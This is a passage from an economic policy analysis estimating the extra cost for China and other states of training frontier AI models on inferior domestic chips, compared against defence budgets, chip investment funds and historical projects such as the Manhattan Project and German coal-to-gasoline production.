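| Duration | about 33 days | Cunningham's estimate |
| Price of the chips | about $0.75 billion | 50,000 chips at $15,000 |

Meituan gives the chip time only as "millions of accelerator-hours". Cunningham's estimate of 1.7 million chip-days is about 41 million hours, so the two figures agree only if "millions" means tens of millions. He infers the type of chip from Meituan's remark that each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, which has at least 112. It leaves the older 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip.

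About 3,200 GB300s could have done the same work in 33 days for $0.13 billion. Meituan's extra bill was therefore around $0.6 billion, and its total bill was about six times what the GB300s would have cost. That is above the usual range of two to five times, but the 910B is a 2022 chip and the GB300 is three years newer.

If the model had been of conventional design, with all 1.6 trillion parameters active for every token, Cunningham calculates that the run would have taken 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times as much as it did. On the same schedule, the extra bill would have been about $20 billion. Meituan also fitted the model to its hardware by storing recurring patterns of tokens in a table of 135 billion parameters, which shifted some of the work from calculation to memory. It says the way it wired the cluster raised training speed by about 30%. A state can therefore reduce its extra bill through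 model design, without better chips.

The money bought Meituan a good model but not a leading one. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that, by the company's figures, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind two versions of Claude Opus. Third-party tests cited by Cunningham place it lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The run shows that $0.75 billion of old Chinese chips can produce a competent model. It is weaker evidence about the cost of a frontier run, since Meituan hasn't published how long the training took, what utilisation it reached or how often chips failed.

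### Buying a cluster or paying for its time

A cluster still works after a training run ends. The owner can train the next model on it or use it to serve customers, so charging its whole price to one run overstates that run's cost.

Accountants deal with this by spreading the price over the equipment's useful life. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American data centre, each dollar spent on servers and networks costs 24 cents a year, including the return investors expect. At that rate, the $1.0 billion of Huawei chips costs $240 million a year, or $32 million for a 49-day run. The GB300s would cost $7 million for the same run. The extra bill is then about $25 million, about a thirtieth of the extra $0.8 billion the state would pay up front.

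Those amounts also cover only the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a whole American data centre, including construction, staff and electricity, costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. Its projection for the new Horinger building implies that each 950DT and its share of the servers draw about 1.8 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them would need 89 megawatts. At the American rate, running them for 49 days would cost about $100 million, compared with $12 million for the Nvidia cluster. A state that already had the chips would therefore pay at most about $90 million extra for a run the size of Kimi K3's.

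The right figure depends on what the state would otherwise do with the hardware. If Chinese firms have plenty of paying work for the chips, the cost of the run is only the value of the chips' time for the weeks it takes. But a government that builds its first cluster to train one model, and has no other use for it, bears the full price of the cluster.

The yearly cost also depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI puts it at $8.5 billion for the gigawatt data centre, rising to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falling to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, chips can often work for much longer than three years, but by then it is worthwhile to replace them with better ones. A state that cannot buy better chips has less reason to replace its old ones, so it may spread their price over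 more years than an American company would.

### The rest of the programme

Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing in a training programme, in line with Denain and Wu's findings. Before the final run, developers compare architectures and sets of training data, usually by training many smaller models. Afterwards they extend the model to handle longer texts and do the post-training. Much of that work is having the model generate huge numbers of trial answers and scoring them.

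If the final run is a fifth of the total, a programme for a K3-size model takes about 12 million chip-days on the 950DT, which the same 50,000 chips could complete in eight months. Cunningham's estimate is 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year, which would cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

A state that buys its chips may pay little more for a programme than for a single run, if it is willing to wait. If the state counts only the chips' time, a programme costs five times as much as a single run, and the extra bill rises from $25–90 million to $130–450 million.

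Some of this work doesn't need the best domestic chips. Generating trial answers resembles ordinary use of a finished model, where Huawei's disadvantage is smaller. Experiments can also run on chips from other Chinese makers, such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025. The makers' software and number formats differ too much to combine their chips in one large run, but a developer can use the other chips for smaller jobs and keep its Huawei cluster free for the main run.

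### The largest runs and a year of research

The earlier figure of nearly $1 billion for a run of Grok 4's size assumed H100-class chips. On GB300s, the same run would cost about $240 million, at the speed Cunningham assumes and Epoch AI's yearly cost. A billion dollars now buys roughly 2×10²⁷ FLOP, four times as much as Grok 4 used. No developer has disclosed a run of that size, but the largest runs would have reached about that size by mid-2026 if training compute had grown fivefold a year, so $1 billion is still a reasonable figure for the largest run.

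Companies publish their total computing costs more readily than the cost of any one training run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. It spent another $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

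These totals include the cost of serving customers, which a state that only wants to train a model can avoid. If a $1 billion run is a tenth of a developer's research computing, as at OpenAI, that computing costs about $10 billion a year. This figure is a guess, but it is plausible for a leading developer because it is a little over half of what Anthropic was on course to spend on all its computing in 2026.

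The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn puts the price of a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's newest chips at up to $47 billion, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that is for server racks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the 946-megawatt data centre of the same name in Memphis, which uses Nvidia's previous generation of chips, cost $35.8 billion.

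At Epoch AI's rate, a $1 billion run would occupy a one-gigawatt data centre for about six weeks. A state with no cluster could build a smaller one and train for longer. For a run of 8.6 months, the longest Epoch AI considers worth planning, it would need about 165 megawatts of Nvidia chips or their equivalent. The Nvidia cluster would cost $6.2 billion at Colossus 2's price per megawatt.

The table gives the extra bill for each of these at three values of the cost multiple from the previous section:

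| What the state wants to match | Cost on the best chips | Extra bill at 2 | At 3.5 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3-size run in 49 days, chips bought | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Largest run, charged for its time | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Smallest cluster for the largest run, bought | $6.2 billion | $6.2 billion | $15.5 billion | $25 billion |
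| One-gigawatt data centre for a year | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $21 billion | $34 billion |
| Leading developer's research for a year | $10 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| One-gigawatt data centre, bought | $47 billion | $47 billion | $118 billion | $188 billion |
| All OpenAI's computing in 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion | $125 billion | $200 billion |

In the gigawatt rows, the state uses several gigawatts of Huawei chips to match the computing power of a one-gigawatt Nvidia site.

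### Electricity and buildings

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI's model data centre pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at 71% of capacity on average, and uses another 14% for cooling and other overheads. That comes to about $0.6 billion a year for a gigawatt, or 7% of the total. Foxconn's figure for its newest design is $1.3 billion a year, which would raise the share to about 14%. Most of the difference comes from the assumed price, since even a site that drew a full gigawatt all year would have to pay nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour to spend that much.

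The extra electricity a Huawei run needs is uncertain. Cunningham's energy estimates for inference suggested about three times as much as a run on GB300s. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger suggests almost nine times as much, because it implies that a 950DT draws nearly as much power as an Nvidia chip but does about a tenth of the training work. Chinese industrial users pay about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to ChinaTalk, against 9 cents in the United States, so the same electricity costs about a third less in China.

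A $1 billion run that uses $70 million of electricity on Nvidia chips would therefore use $140 million to $410 million of electricity on Huawei chips. At a multiple of 3.5, the table already includes $245 million for electricity, so a more exact figure would hardly change the total. Even on the higher estimate of power use, the K3-size run would need only about $7 million of electricity, compared with $1.0 billion of chips.

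Buildings add more to the bill than electricity does, but they cost less in China. ChinaTalk puts data centre construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. At those prices, the Huawei cluster's buildings would cost about five times as much as the Nvidia cluster's if it needs nearly nine times the power, and less than twice as much if it needs three times the power. In either case, including buildings does not raise the overall cost multiple much above the usual range.

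ChinaTalk's own comparison gives a much lower penalty. It covers two hypothetical 400-megawatt data centres, one with Nvidia's GB200 racks and the other with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. Over three years, including electricity and staff, the Nvidia centre costs about $10.4 billion and the Huawei centre $6.9 billion. The Huawei centre has about half the computing power, so the same amount of computing costs 1.3 times as much. But ChinaTalk assumes that both systems are limited by memory speed, and memory is Huawei's greatest strength. It also leaves out the losses when thousands of racks work on one run, so 1.3 is too low for large-scale training.

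### From billions to hundreds of billions

At a multiple of 2, the extra bill reaches $100 billion when the same computing would cost $100 billion on the best chips. At 3.5 it reaches that level when the best chips would cost $40 billion, and at 5 when they would cost $25 billion. At the two higher multiples, matching the computing of one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips is enough to add $100 billion to the bill. The largest site now running is about that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it as the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts.

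Matching a leading company's long-term plans would cost far more. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed a $518 billion computing bill, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). A month later, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put the company's total commitments at about $800 billion. Even at a multiple of 2, a state that wanted the same computing power would pay an extra half a trillion dollars or more. But much of that capacity will serve customers, and a state can train a frontier model without it.

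A single run could also become that expensive soon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, that cluster would cost $80 billion, or about $62 billion if chips offer 30% more computing per dollar by then. At the lower price, a state that had to buy equivalent computing power on inferior chips would pay an extra $62 billion at a multiple of 2, $155 billion at 3.5 and $248 billion at 5.

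If the state counts only the cost of the chips' time, the extra bill takes longer to reach $100 billion. With computation growing fivefold a year and chips improving by 30% a year, the cost of the largest run grows almost fourfold a year. Starting from $1 billion in 2026, it would reach $40 billion in 2029, and training at 3.5 times that cost would add $100 billion. Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. It calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, even fourfold yearly growth in their computing would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

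## Could defence budgets and chip funds cover the bill?

If training on Chinese chips costs 3.5 times as much as on Nvidia's, China could cover the extra cost of the largest training run with less than 1% of its official annual defence budget, and the extra cost of a year of frontier research with about 9%. Matching a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips would take 43% of a year's defence budget, so China would have to spread the cost over several years or borrow. Russia and India could pay for a single run, but the larger costs would displace much of their military spending. Iran could train at the frontier only if it spent as much as it would on a war, and North Korea could not afford to even at that level of spending.

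### Defence budgets in China and the United States

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses one definition of military spending to compare countries. SIPRI (2026) puts American spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at an estimated $336 billion, or 1.7% of China's GDP. China's spending has risen for 31 years in a row.

The Chinese government's own figure is lower. China's Ministry of Finance gives 1.78 trillion yuan for defence in 2025 and budgets 1.91 trillion for 2026 in its *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). The Washington think tank CSIS converts these sums to about $247 billion and $277 billion in *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*

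SIPRI's estimate for 2025 is therefore 36% above the official figure. SIPRI adds five items that it considers military but the official budget leaves out: the coast guard, the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary internal security force), payments to demobilised and retired soldiers, and further spending on military research and on construction. In 2019 these came to 448 billion yuan, or 27% of SIPRI's total, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China’s military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021). SIPRI's figure may be too low because it leaves out subsidies to state-owned arms companies, for which SIPRI has no accurate data. The Pentagon estimates that spending is 32% to 63% above the official budget.

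A government can't easily move money for pensions or the coast guard into AI, so the official defence budget is a better guide to what China could divert. SIPRI's figures are better for comparing states.

American totals also depend on what they include. The White House's Office of Management and Budget gives $1 trillion for defence in 2026. Liang and Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*, count $1.05 trillion, including nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and about $156 billion from a separate law passed in 2025. For 2027 the administration has asked for $1.5 trillion. The $441 billion increase alone is more than SIPRI's estimate of China's entire military spending. Congress had not approved the request a month before the fiscal year began in October, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental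 Request*.

Most of the extra bills seem comparable in cost to one large weapons programme. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to its Columbia-class submarines and $13.9 billion to its Virginia class. The total, $23.8 billion, is almost as much as the $25 billion extra bill for a year of frontier research.

### The Big Fund

The Chinese government's best-known chip investment fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Its first phase, in 2014, raised 138.7 billion yuan, according to Fortune (2024), and its second, in 2019, raised about 204 billion. The third phase, which the government registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion at the time), about as much as the first two combined.

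The third phase has 19 shareholders. TechNode (2024) reports that the Ministry of Finance holds 17.4% and the investment arm of China Development Bank, a state lender, holds 10.5%. TrendForce also names four of the largest state-owned banks and an investment company owned by the Shanghai government. The finance ministry and the development bank also invested in the first two phases, along with state companies such as China Tobacco, but the big banks joined only for the third.

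The fund mostly buys shares in chip companies. In June 2026, after a record buyout, it became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). A main aim of the third phase is to develop Chinese chipmaking equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III*, because export controls keep out the best foreign machines. So the fund doesn't pay for training runs, but if its investments succeed, they reduce the cost multiple of later runs.

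Some of the money was wasted. Fortune mentions notable failures and corruption scandals in China's earlier attempts to build a chip industry, and in 2022 Chinese investigators opened corruption cases against the fund's head and several executives of the firm that managed its investments. No reliable public total exists for the losses, but the first phase could have lost at most its full 138.7 billion yuan. Over the ten years to 2024, that would have averaged about $2 billion a year, or 0.7% of the current defence budget. Two years after the investigations began, the government raised its largest phase yet. Beijing evidently tolerates considerable waste in this industry, which matters for how it would view a cost multiple of 3.5.

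Other state-owned firms are now setting up their own, much smaller chip funds. The insurer China Life plans one of $737 million (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

### Larger packages and total industrial policy

Press reports describe several larger packages that had not been adopted when the reports appeared. The Business Standard's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* reports that three unnamed sources told Reuters in December 2022 of a plan for more than 1 trillion yuan over five years, mainly in subsidies and tax credits. Three years later, officials were discussing incentives of 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion) but had not settled the amount or chosen the companies, according to Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025).

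The largest proposal would fund computing rather than chipmaking. The Business Times' *China prepares 2 trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026) reported in June that government agencies were drafting a 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) plan for a national network of computing hubs. The Decoder adds that 80% of the chips would have to be Chinese, and that the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan with power infrastructure. Neither figure includes what companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend themselves.

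Even the whole $295 billion plan would buy only as much computing power as 1.8 gigawatts of Nvidia's newest chips. This assumes that a gigawatt of those chips costs $47 billion and that the multiple is 3.5, which puts the equivalent computing power on Chinese chips at about $165 billion. The plan would match 3.1 gigawatts at a multiple of 2 and 1.3 gigawatts at a multiple of 5. That is still more than enough for any single training run so far, but the hubs are meant to serve the whole economy, so a frontier developer would get only part of them.

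Published estimates of China's total spending on industrial policy, including cash subsidies, tax breaks, and cheap credit and land, range from about 1.7% of GDP in 2019 to about 4% in more recent years. The higher figure comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund. SIPRI's figures imply a Chinese GDP of just under $20 trillion, so the range is about $340 billion to $790 billion a year. Even by the lower estimate, China spends at least as much on industrial policy as on its armed forces.

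### How to compare a bill with a budget

A bill can look too large or too small when it is compared with a budget that covers a different period. The Big Fund's third phase has $47.5 billion, but the fund's phases have come about five years apart, so its capital amounts to roughly $9.5 billion a year. That is less than half of the $25 billion extra bill for a year of research, whereas the full $47.5 billion is almost twice the bill. Comparing the whole price of a data centre with one year's budget makes the bill look too large, because construction may take several years and the equipment lasts for several more.

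Governments also spend less than they announce, or spend it later. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States allocated $127 billion to the Pentagon for support to Ukraine, but it had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI. In 2025 China's central government spent 97.4% of its approved science and technology budget, but under 78% of its budget for stockpiling grain and other materials. Money in a plan that officials are still drafting is much less certain to be spent than money already allocated or budgeted.

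The subsidy in an equity investment is smaller than the investment itself. When the Big Fund buys shares in SMIC, it owns part of the company and may later sell at a profit, so the subsidy is only the return it gives up. If the fund accepted 5 percentage points a year less than private investors would demand on its $47.5 billion, the subsidy would be about $2.4 billion a year. The invested money is at risk, but the state has not given it away. By contrast, chips bought for a training run lose most of their value within a few years.

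The yardsticks also cannot be added together. The Ministry of Finance put 60 billion yuan into the Big Fund's third phase, so a total that included both the fund and the public budget could count that money twice. Estimates of industrial policy spending overlap with both.

The dollar figures also depend on how yuan are converted. The third phase's 344 billion yuan was worth $47.5 billion in 2024, but is worth almost $50 billion at the rate CSIS uses for the 2026 defence budget. Purchasing power makes a bigger difference, because many things, especially labour, cost less in China than in America. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, whose 2024 study CSIS cites, adjusted for this and put China's defence spending that year at $471 billion, about 1.4 times its value at market exchange rates.

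The $118 billion extra bill for a gigawatt of computing is 35% of SIPRI's estimate of China's defence budget at market exchange rates. The bill is calculated at market rates, so the budget has to be as well. Using the adjusted budget of $471 billion would wrongly give 25%. The adjusted figure is useful for judging how many soldiers and ships China gets for its money.

Finally, most of any budget is already committed. China reported to the United Nations that equipment made up 42.4% of its military spending in 2024. If that share still holds, the equipment budget for 2026 is about $117 billion, almost exactly the gigawatt's extra cost. To cover that cost in one year from the defence budget alone, China would have to stop buying equipment or cut deeply into pay and training.

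### What share of its spending China would need

The table compares four of the extra bills from the previous section with Chinese spending, using a cost multiple of 3.5 and market exchange rates. The first bill covers computing time for the largest run, if the state already has the chips. The second covers buying the smallest cluster that could complete that run within 8.6 months.

| Chinese spending | Largest run, time only ($2.5 billion) | Cluster for that run ($15.5 billion) | Year of research ($25 billion) | Gigawatt site ($118 billion) |
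|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget, 2026 ($277 billion) | 0.9% | 5.6% | 9% | 43% |
| Military spending, SIPRI, 2025 ($336 billion) | 0.7% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 35% |
| Central science and technology budget, 2026 ($62 billion) | 4% | 25% | 40% | 190% |
| General public spending, 2026 ($4.35 trillion) | 0.06% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Industrial policy, per year ($340 billion to $790 billion) | 0.3–0.7% | 2–5% | 3–7% | 15–35% |
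| Big Fund's third phase, per year ($9.5 billion) | 26% | 163% | 263% | over 1,200% |

Every percentage falls to 0.4 times its value at a multiple of 2 and rises to 1.6 times its value at a multiple of 5. A year of research would take 3.6% of the official defence budget at the lower multiple and 14% at the higher one.

China could cover the two smaller bills from ordinary budget growth. The official defence budget rose by 125 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in 2026, more than the extra cost of the cluster. The central science and technology budget rose by $5.6 billion, about twice the extra cost of the largest run's computing time. The extra cost of a year of research would exceed one year's growth in defence spending, and it would recur every year.

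The extra cost of the gigawatt site is the first that would force China to make trade-offs, although building more slowly would ease them. Spread over three years, the $118 billion would come to about $39 billion a year, or 14% of the defence budget. Beijing could also borrow. In 2026 it is issuing 800 billion yuan ($116 billion) of very long-term bonds to fund what it calls major national strategies and security capacity. Bonds of this kind supported more than 1,400 projects in 2025. A second issue of the same size would cover nearly all of the extra cost. It would add about 0.5% of GDP to the government's debt but would not raise the official deficit, because the Ministry of Finance records these bonds in a separate budget.

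The timing would be awkward, because public revenue fell by 1.7% in 2025 and the Ministry of Finance is telling government bodies to keep spending tight. But a government already running a deficit of 5.89 trillion yuan can borrow another 0.8 trillion for something it regards as vital.

China can afford to train a frontier model on inferior chips, but the bill becomes too large if it tries to match more than one site. Matching all of OpenAI's computing in 2026 would cost an extra $125 billion, or 45% of China's official defence budget. The largest American technology companies together plan to spend about $725 billion on AI in 2026, according to The Decoder. If all of that bought computing power, matching it at 3.5 times the cost would take an extra $1.8 trillion, or about 40% of China's general public budget.

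### States with smaller budgets

For other states, the table uses SIPRI's estimates of military spending in 2025. Their figures rest on the generous assumption that these states could buy Chinese chips at the prices Chinese developers pay. A state that had to design and manufacture its own chips would face a much higher multiple.

| State | Military spending | Largest run, time only | Cluster for that run | Year of research | Gigawatt site |
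|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $336 billion | 0.7% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 35% |
| Russia | $190 billion | 1.3% | 8.2% | 13% | 62% |
| India | $92.1 billion | 2.7% | 17% | 27% | 128% |
| Iran | $7.4 billion | 34% | 209% | 338% | about 1,600% |

These percentages cover only the extra cost. A state that already planned to train at the frontier would have paid the rest anyway. A state starting from nothing has to pay the full cost, which at a multiple of 3.5 is 1.4 times the extra cost, or $21.7 billion for the cluster and $35 billion for a year of research.

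Few states could pay either bill comfortably. The extra cost of a year's research would be less than a tenth of military spending in only two states, the United States and China, and less than a quarter in only two more, Russia and Germany. Only 25 of the states that SIPRI ranks spend more on their armed forces than the extra cost of the cluster alone.

Russia's defence budget is large, but the war in Ukraine absorbs it. Military spending took 7.5% of GDP and 20% of government spending in 2025, the highest share of government spending SIPRI has recorded for the country. A full year of research would cost the equivalent of almost 4% of government spending, and the money would probably have to come from the war. Russia has shown that it will pay more to get round restrictions. Sanctions forced it to import advanced components from or through other countries, and SIPRI finds that this raised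 its overall procurement costs, partly because the new suppliers charge more.

India's military budget is half of Russia's, but its economy is larger. SIPRI's figures imply a GDP of about $4 trillion, so a full year of research would cost 0.9% of GDP, compared with 1.4% for Russia. India could raise that money through taxes or borrowing without dismantling its armed forces. It has also raised spending quickly in a crisis, revising its spending on military aircraft to 50% above the original budget after the conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. For both India and Russia, cost would seriously constrain a long programme but would not rule out a single frontier run.

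Iran's position is much worse, though the official figure probably exaggerates the problem, because oil revenue pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside the military budget. Even if Iran spends twice the official amount, the full cost of the cluster would be about one and a half times its actual annual military spending. The cluster would cost about 6% of GDP, and a year of research about 10%. Iran would therefore have to spend a share of GDP on AI alone comparable to the 7.5% that Russia spends on its armed forces during a major war.

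SIPRI publishes no estimate for North Korea. Outside estimates put the country's economy at around $30 billion a year, less than the $35 billion cost of a year of frontier research. The cluster would cost about 70% of a year's output. Ukraine spent 40% of its GDP on its armed forces in 2025, the highest share in the world, and received $52.2 billion from its partners to support its state budget. If North Korea managed the same share without such help, it would have $12 billion, little more than half the price of the cluster. Cost alone therefore rules out frontier training for North Korea, and for Iran except in a national emergency.

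Iran and North Korea could both afford to train a weaker model. The Huawei chips for a 90-day run the size of Kimi K3's would cost about $1.8 billion, installed. That is a quarter of Iran's official military budget, but about 0.5% of its GDP. For North Korea it is about 6% of GDP, which would be painful but possible for a government that already puts weapons ahead of living standards. A cost multiple of 3.5 could therefore prevent poor states from training frontier models, but they could still afford a model a year or more behind if they found a seller for the chips.

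## What have states paid before for projects they thought decisive?

At its peak in the 1940s, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of China's GDP is now about $79 billion a year, three times the extra $25 billion that a year of frontier research would cost on inferior chips if those chips made it 3.5 times as expensive. States have also paid higher multiples when they could not rely on a cheaper source. Germany in the 1930s made gasoline from coal at up to ten times the price of foreign gasoline. But most of these programmes were expected to end, and several were part of a war or preparations for one.

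### The scale of the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked how much computing the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on its largest technological projects. They put peak spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of GDP, which would be $122 billion a year in the American economy of 2025. For NASA at the height of the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, they use 0.8%, or $244 billion.

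Berg and Ho's figure for the Manhattan Project, 0.4% of GDP, is better supported than their 0.8% for space. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* also gives 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, but it gives 0.4% for Apollo too. Part of the difference is that Berg and Ho count all of NASA, and Apollo received only $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in 1966. But those amounts still imply only about 0.6% of GDP for the whole agency.

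The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak spending to 1946, but other accounts suggest it came earlier. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, shows that $1.89 billion of the total of about $2.2 billion had been spent by the end of 1945. Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* puts the peak in mid-1944. The American economy was about the same size in 1944 and 1946, so the date makes little difference to peak spending as a percentage of GDP.

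The table applies these shares to China's GDP of just under $20 trillion and compares the resulting amounts with two of the extra bills at a multiple of 3.5. It includes the American energy research programme that followed the 1973 oil crisis.

| Programme at its peak | Share of US GDP | Same share of China's GDP | Compared with a year of research ($25 billion) | Compared with a gigawatt site ($118 billion) |
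|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy research, 1980 | 0.1% | $20 billion | 0.8 times | 0.2 times |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $79 billion | 3.2 times | 0.7 times |
| Apollo alone, 1966 | 0.4% | $79 billion | 3.2 times | 0.7 times |
| All of NASA, from Congressional Research Service figures | 0.6% | $119 billion | 4.7 times | 1.0 times |
| All of NASA, Berg and Ho | 0.8% | $158 billion | 6.3 times | 1.3 times |

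Share of GDP is a better guide than inflation-adjusted cost to what the United States gave up for the Manhattan Project, because the American economy was far smaller in 1944. Adjusting only for inflation makes past projects look much smaller. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the whole Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's money, about the same as the $35 billion full cost of one year of frontier research on Chinese chips.

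Berg and Ho estimate that $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2027. They also estimate that if one project took over all the AI chips in the United States, it would have 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Their final estimate is 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the size of Grok 4's training run. Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which they think the government could secure by taking over gas plants already planned for 2027.

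If China spent 0.8% of its GDP in the same way and paid 3.5 times as much for computing, Berg and Ho's first calculation would give about 2.2×10²⁸ FLOP, still more than 40 times Grok 4's training run. This assumes someone could supply the chips. Berg and Ho make a similar assumption for the United States, and they acknowledge leaving out geopolitical obstacles and the effect of such a large order on prices.

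American companies have since gone well past Apollo's scale with private money. The largest of them plan to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026, more than 2% of American GDP. If China spent $158 billion a year on inferior chips, and the same computing cost 3.5 times as much on them, it would get the computing that $45 billion buys in the United States. That is about 6% of what the American companies' spending would buy.

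### Paying for every route to the bomb

A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor produces. In 1942 nobody knew which method of obtaining either material would work on an industrial scale, so the United States built plants for several at once. Wellerstein gives their costs to the end of 1945:

| Route | Plant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
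| Uranium, by gaseous diffusion | K-25 | $512 million |
| Uranium, by electromagnetic separation | Y-12 | $478 million |
| Uranium, by thermal diffusion | S-50 | $16 million |
| Plutonium, in reactors | Hanford | $390 million |
| Heavy water, as a back-up for the reactors | four smaller plants | $27 million |

The Manhattan Project's uranium, plutonium and heavy water plants together cost $1.42 billion, 3.6 times as much as the Hanford plutonium plant alone. A planner who had known that plutonium would work could in principle have built only Hanford. But the uranium plants were also useful. They fed partly enriched material to one another, and their product went into the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The heavy water plants came closest to being only a backup, because the Hanford reactors used graphite as their moderator and it worked.

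President Roosevelt tentatively approved the atomic bomb project in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was about 15 times as much, although it covered two more years. No one made the project's leaders justify the increase. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", even though they knew almost nothing about the work.

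General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also put speed ahead of using the material efficiently. After the first test, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from one bomb into several bombs of the more efficient implosion type. Wellerstein says Groves refused because he wanted the existing bomb ready as soon as possible.

The United States thus paid several times the minimum cost for an earlier and more certain result. Unlike a state that knows its chips are inferior, the American planners did not know which route was the expensive one, and they expected at least one to be good.

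### Gasoline from coal

Germany chose to make liquid fuel from coal knowing that this was the expensive method. It had plenty of coal but very little oil, and it had learned from the blockade in the First World War how easily an enemy could cut off its imports. The chemist Friedrich Bergius had invented the process, called hydrogenation, which combines coal with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The chemical company IG Farben began production at its Leuna works in 1927.

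A glut then brought down the world oil price. By 1931 Leuna's gasoline cost up to ten times as much as gasoline loaded onto tankers in the Gulf of Mexico, according to a chapter of Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry reposted as *germany ww2 oil* (2019). Some IG Farben executives wanted to abandon the project. Frank Howard, Standard Oil's head of research, thought fuel from coal could probably never compete with crude oil on cost, but he expected "the nationalistic factor" to produce protected industries in countries willing to pay for them.

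Hitler promised to support the programme in 1932, before he took power. In December 1933 his government guaranteed IG Farben a price and a sales volume, in a contract important enough to need his personal attention, according to a Nuremberg trial record in the Mazal Library. An IG Farben witness told the Nuremberg Military Tribunal that the government wanted 350,000 tons of gasoline a year from Leuna to save foreign exchange. The world price therefore understates what imported fuel cost Germany, which had to pay for it in currencies it lacked.

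Germany used tariffs to protect its synthetic fuel from foreign competition. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, reports that the duty on imported gasoline reached 271 Reichsmarks a ton in 1936. According to a BIOS report, an IG Farben director told British investigators after the war that hydrogenation had cost 24 to 25 pfennigs a kilogram, or 240 to 250 Reichsmarks a ton. The duty alone exceeded this, so on these figures German synthetic fuel could have undersold imported gasoline even if importers had got it for free.

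At the official exchange rate, that production cost was about 27 cents a US gallon. Gasoline at the Gulf sold for around 5 cents in the later 1930s, so the synthetic fuel cost about five times as much before shipping. Krammer says only that imports were several times cheaper. The tenfold figure therefore describes a small, new plant during a collapse in world prices. Germany probably paid closer to five times the world price for most of its synthetic fuel.

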